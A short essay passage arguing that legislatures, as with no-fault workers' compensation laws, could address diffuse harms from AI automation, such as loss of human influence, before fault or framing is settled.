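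A legislature can act where a court can't find anyone at fault. In the nineteenth century, an American factory worker who lost a hand usually had to prove that the employer had been negligent, and often got nothing. Germany in 1884 and most American states by 1920 made employers or their insurers pay for workplace injuries regardless of fault. A legislature could similarly tax automation, or require banks to keep enough loan officers to operate without AI, before anyone had settled whether to call the problem AI risk or governance failure. But a workplace injury is much easier to establish than a population's loss of influence, which researchers are still working out how to measure.
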